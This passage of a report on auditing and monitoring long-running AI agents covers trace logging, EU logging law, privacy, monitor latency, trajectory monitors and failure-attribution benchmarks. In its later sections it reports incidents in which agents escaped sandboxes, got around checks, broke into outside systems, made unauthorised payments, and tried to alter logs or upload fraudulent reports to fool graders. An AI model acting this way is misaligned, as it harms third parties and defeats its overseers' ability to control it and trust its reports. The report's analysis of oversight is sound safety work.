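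The operator must also decide what the agent should do when the recorder fails. If the agent continues, it acts without a record, and if it stops, a logging fault halts useful work. For the ledger agent, a reasonable compromise would be to allow searches but refuse new entries until the recorder is working again.

### What experts recommend and the law requires

Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability in a list of ten principles for managing agents. They want authorised people to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. They recommend that developers log inputs, tool calls and results, and that companies deploying agents protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them should keep their audit trails consistent. These recommendations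 have no legal force.

The Singapore group also wants developers to record the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Agent Flight Recorder leaves reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may reveal private information, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, but the tool calls are much better evidence of what happened.

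Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require the logs to be cryptographically protected against tampering.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law that came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The law's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and from 2 August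 2028 for high-risk systems built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

An agent is not high-risk just because it runs for days or handles money. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as an example of high-risk systems. An agent that reconciles a company's ledger is probably not covered by the duty, but it probably would be if the company also used it to decide which individual customers could buy on credit.

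### Privacy, retention and storage

A useful trace can contain salaries, addresses and bank details, which makes it a target for thieves. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and warns that they may be costly to store, subject to regulation or not suitable for everyone who reads the monitoring data. But a trace without the tool calls' arguments would show that the ledger agent posted a correction and not whether the account was closed.

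OpenTelemetry suggests storing sensitive content separately, under tighter access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. Agent Flight Recorder takes a similar approach and can encrypt the content of each entry with its own key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. This protection depends on the auditor's cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can read every entry in it.

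Encryption also helps when a company has to delete personal data. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, but destroying its key makes the content unreadable and leaves the hashes intact. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one entry's key is not enough, because the recorder can regenerate that key from the batch key. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key while keeping any other entries it needs readable. It also has to deal with the master key, which generates the batch keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European privacy law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining data reveal.

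Deleting a trace's content early generally protects privacy, but some mistakes are discovered late. An accountant may find a correction to a closed account only when preparing the annual accounts. A company could delete the content after a few months and keep the hashes for years, but the hashes would prove only that an entry had existed. Someone would still need a copy of the content to learn which account the agent had changed.

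The storage a trace needs depends heavily on what the harness saves. In the earlier 100-turn run, the model reads 5.45 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, saving the full input to every model call would take 22 megabytes, while saving each piece of text only once would take about 0.4 megabytes.

Monitoring systems often save space by keeping only a sample of traces. This works for measuring average speed or cost, but a system that keeps one trace in ten has a 90% chance of discarding a trace that contains a harmful call. For the ledger agent, it would be safer to shorten the results of routine searches and keep a full entry for every call that changes something.

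## Whether traces are read in time to prevent harm

A complete trace lets a company reconstruct the harm an agent has done. To prevent harm, the harness has to record the dangerous action, a person or program has to read the entry and recognise the problem, and someone or something has to pause the run before a step that nobody can reverse. If *T* is the time between the first warning sign and that step, the company can prevent the harm only if

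*d*<sub>record</sub> + *d*<sub>read</sub> + *d*<sub>recognise</sub> + *d*<sub>pause</sub> < *T*,

where each *d* is the delay at one link in the chain.

Suppose that at 14:31 the ledger agent changes the bank details in Halden's supplier record, which the accountant never asked it to do. At 15:00 the company's payment system will send $40,000 to whatever account the record contains, and the bank will not be able to recall the money. *T* is therefore 29 minutes, and a delay at any link can use it up:

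| Link | In time | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The entry reaches the log at 14:31 | The recorder uploads entries once an hour, next at 15:10 |
| Read | A monitoring program reads it at 14:32 | The accountant reads the log on Fridays |
| Recognise | At 14:33 the program flags a change outside the assignment | The program checks only that the agent may use the tool |
| Pause | At 14:35 the harness pauses the run and a clerk holds the payment | The alert sits in an inbox until 15:30 |

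The clerk is needed because the payment system runs separately from the agent and would send the money even if the agent had stopped. In all four late cases the trace is accurate, and the accountant can use it afterwards to work out how the company lost $40,000.

The company could also lengthen *T*. If the payment system waited a day after any change to a supplier's bank details, someone who read the log every morning could stop the payment. This may be cheaper than a faster monitor, but it works only for harms that the company can postpone.

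### Judging a sequence of actions

The simplest monitoring program checks each tool call separately. Under the accountant's $1,000 approval rule for Halden entries, it would pass three $600 corrections, even if all three belonged to one $1,800 invoice and the accountant should have seen them. A rule about the total per invoice would catch this case, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

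A trajectory monitor evaluates the whole sequence of actions so far and can alert someone or pause the run. It is often a language model that compares the trace with the user's request and constraints. It might detect, without a rule written for either case, that the three corrections share an invoice, or that an agent assigned to match payments has spent an hour on supplier records. It needs the start of the run as well as the latest turns. Gemini CLI's loop judge went wrong partly because it did not receive the user's request.

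Rereading the whole trajectory after every turn is expensive. In the earlier 100-turn example, a monitor that did this would process about 5.55 million tokens, slightly more than the agent itself. Reading it after every tenth turn would take only 600,000 tokens, but the agent could take nine more turns after a harmful one before the monitor saw it. Caching would reduce the cost in both cases.

### OpenAI's long-running model

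*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI then adopted a trajectory monitor.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest for training small language models and was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then submitted its results there. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A monitor would have had an hour to intervene before the results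 were published.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check. OpenAI uses the case to argue that a sequence of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. Because its models had become worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, it also trained the model to do this better, and it reports that the trained model stayed within bounds for longer. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor checks the trajectory during the run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

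OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and published no detection rates. It could not recreate the original situations perfectly, and the model did not always attempt the same action again, so a replay without misconduct could mean that the model behaved differently. Because OpenAI chose cases that had gone wrong, the test also could not show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no count.

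The severity judgement is also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but on a more responsive machine it could have destroyed someone's work.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but objected to the method, arguing that a developer who keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". The replay does not address this objection, because it tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about. A better test would use kinds of misconduct that the monitor's developers had not considered when they built it.

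### Monitors that read after the action

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes or transfers of sensitive data. It runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not undo the action.

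The system can stop a conversation over some connections to the model but can only send alerts over others. It can do neither for customers who use Chat Completions, an older interface. A customer who sets up alerts may therefore wrongly assume that the system can also stop the agent. OpenAI warns that even an alert marked as paused does not confirm that the agent has stopped, and it advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

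Checking a call before it runs avoids this delay. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines each call that needs elevated permissions before the harness runs it. This slows the agent down and covers only those calls. The two kinds of monitor can be used together, with the check before the call guarding against fast actions like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS and the trajectory monitor looking for problems that develop more slowly.

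Monitors that read traces can raise false alarms, and harmful runs are rare enough that most alarms may be false. If a company has 10,000 runs a month and ten exceed their authority, a monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. At 20 minutes each, staff would need about 36 hours a month to check them, and about 100 legitimate runs would be delayed in the meantime. If staff respond by approving flagged runs without checking them, the monitor won't prevent harm.

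Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. A monitor for such a model has to rely more on the tool calls in the trace.

### Finding the faulty step

Researchers have tested whether models can recognise what went wrong in a run, mostly using runs that had already ended. Two early benchmarks, TRAIL and Who&When, appeared in 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the Who&When data as 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems using GPT-4o, with each run labelled with its decisive error, the earliest mistake that caused it to fail.

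The Who&When researchers tried three ways of having a model find the step that caused a failure: reading the whole trace at once, reading it step by step, and repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, an August 2026 survey, calls even the leading models' accuracy at finding the exact step "miserable".

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a successor, TraceElephant, and measures accuracy in three ways. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model blames the right agent. Step-level accuracy requires the right step. A looser version accepts a near miss, so that if *p* is the predicted step and *t* the true one, the answer counts as correct when

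|*p* − *t*| ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is a fixed tolerance.

In the ledger run, the decisive error might be step 212, when the main agent delegated the Halden payments without passing on the order about closed accounts. A model that attributes the failure to step 214, also taken by the main agent, identifies the right agent but the wrong step, yet it gets full credit if scoring allows a tolerance of two steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy in identifying the agent and accuracy in identifying the step do not always improve together.

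Step 214 is close enough for an investigator. But the formula treats an answer two steps late the same as one two steps early, although the late answer is much worse for a monitor that has to prevent the error.

People also find this task hard. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a trace may contain hundreds of steps and only one decisive error, that tracing errors by hand is very expensive and inconsistent, and that experts' labels are often ambiguous. In the ledger run, for example, experts could disagree about whether the decisive error was the main agent's omission or the sub-agent's failure to check the account's status. If experts disagree, part of a model's low score reflects uncertainty about the right answer.

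Newer methods divide the problem into smaller parts. AgentRx has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, tests every step against them, and gives the results to a judge. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to trace an error back to its source. On Who&When, it identified both the responsible agent and the decisive step more accurately than competing methods with each of the three models tested. Recent benchmarks include RootSE, which consists of coding runs full of verbose code. *RecordRoute* (November 2026) tests its method on TraceElephant and another benchmark, CatchBench.

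Every run in Who&When failed, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would raise false alarms about successful runs. The model is also told that the run failed and can read the whole trace, whereas a live monitor has to judge each step before the next one happens. These benchmarks are a reasonable guide to how much models can help an investigator, but even perfect scores would not show how often models would stop a run in time.

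### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* show what happened at each link:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
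| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident, but its leaders do not know about the message board |
| 6–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, and the evaluations resume |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
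| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |

Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered its alert eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had heard about it.

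OpenAI already used monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. This was a gap in coverage, like a turn limit set on the wrong loop. People also missed a chance to act when the late May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI calculated this after the breach, having used hindsight to improve its retrospective monitoring for these kinds of behaviour. The result also may not apply to a model such as Astra, whose reasoning is less revealing.

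OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both targets are met, the pause comes within about an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from one compromised server process to administrative access across several clusters, but too slow for the real case in Mandiant's report, in which a financial-services company's agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour. OpenAI is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

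### Incidents found months later

After the break-in, OpenAI searched its records for other misconduct. By mid-October it had listed 19 incidents on a public page, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found or disclosed them. It added four in October, all from June, and had been unaware of three of them until August or September.

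In one of those cases, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. The model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, so a monitor that read the reasoning at the time would probably have recognised the problem.

In another case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded its research task examined the work but did not consistently flag the behaviour, and it marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. This may be because its main job was to grade the research, but the case shows that having a model read a trace is not enough if that model is assigned to check for something else. In October, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports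 about an evaluation.

OpenAI's search of its records has been slow and expensive. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported in late September that the company still did not know the full extent of the activity, two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. On the day of their report, OpenAI revealed that its agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the records at roughly 50 petabytes, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, put the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

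At that rate, three months of searching would cost over $45 million. A 100-turn ledger trace that stores each piece of text once takes about 0.4 megabytes, so 50 petabytes could hold 125 billion of them. OpenAI's records presumably contain much besides tool calls, but no team could read even a small fraction of them. Reviewing records after the fact at this scale depends on models to choose what people see, and those models can also miss incidents.

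A company can discover an incident without promptly telling the victim. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Australian officials learned of a June breach of a Medicare data portal almost three months after it happened. The agents did not reach individuals' medical records. OpenAI admitted it should have told the government promptly after discovering the breaches. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, considers this the clearest evidence that the company was not identifying and disclosing such incidents appropriately.

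OpenAI said it had not disclosed another case, in which agents had used a wiki, because it resembled misconduct the company had already described. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* also quotes the company as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That may explain why OpenAI did not tell the public, but an organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know about it even if the case resembles earlier ones.

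### Useful records and false assurance

OpenAI could hardly have found a June payment in September, or notified more than 100 organisations, without stored records. The records also helped it build monitors and evaluations that may prevent later incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It supports keeping complete logs, because no agent effectively erased its logs and routine monitoring could therefore have caught every case if someone had applied it.

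This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that successfully erased its logs would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to fool automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

Critics can argue that unread logs give false assurance, since a company may feel protected by records that nobody checks. The records in the Hugging Face case did not prevent harm, but the case does not show that they made anyone careless. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July after repairing the service and removing exposed credentials, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it did so because it trusted the logs.

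OpenAI's July statement about its long-running model shows how an assurance can mislead. On 20 July the company wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. This may have been accurate, but it covered only one monitored deployment. The same day, OpenAI found evidence that agents in evaluations without those monitors had broken into Hugging Face. A report of no observed misconduct is therefore informative only if it also states which runs were examined, how soon after the actions, and what share of known misconduct the monitor catches.
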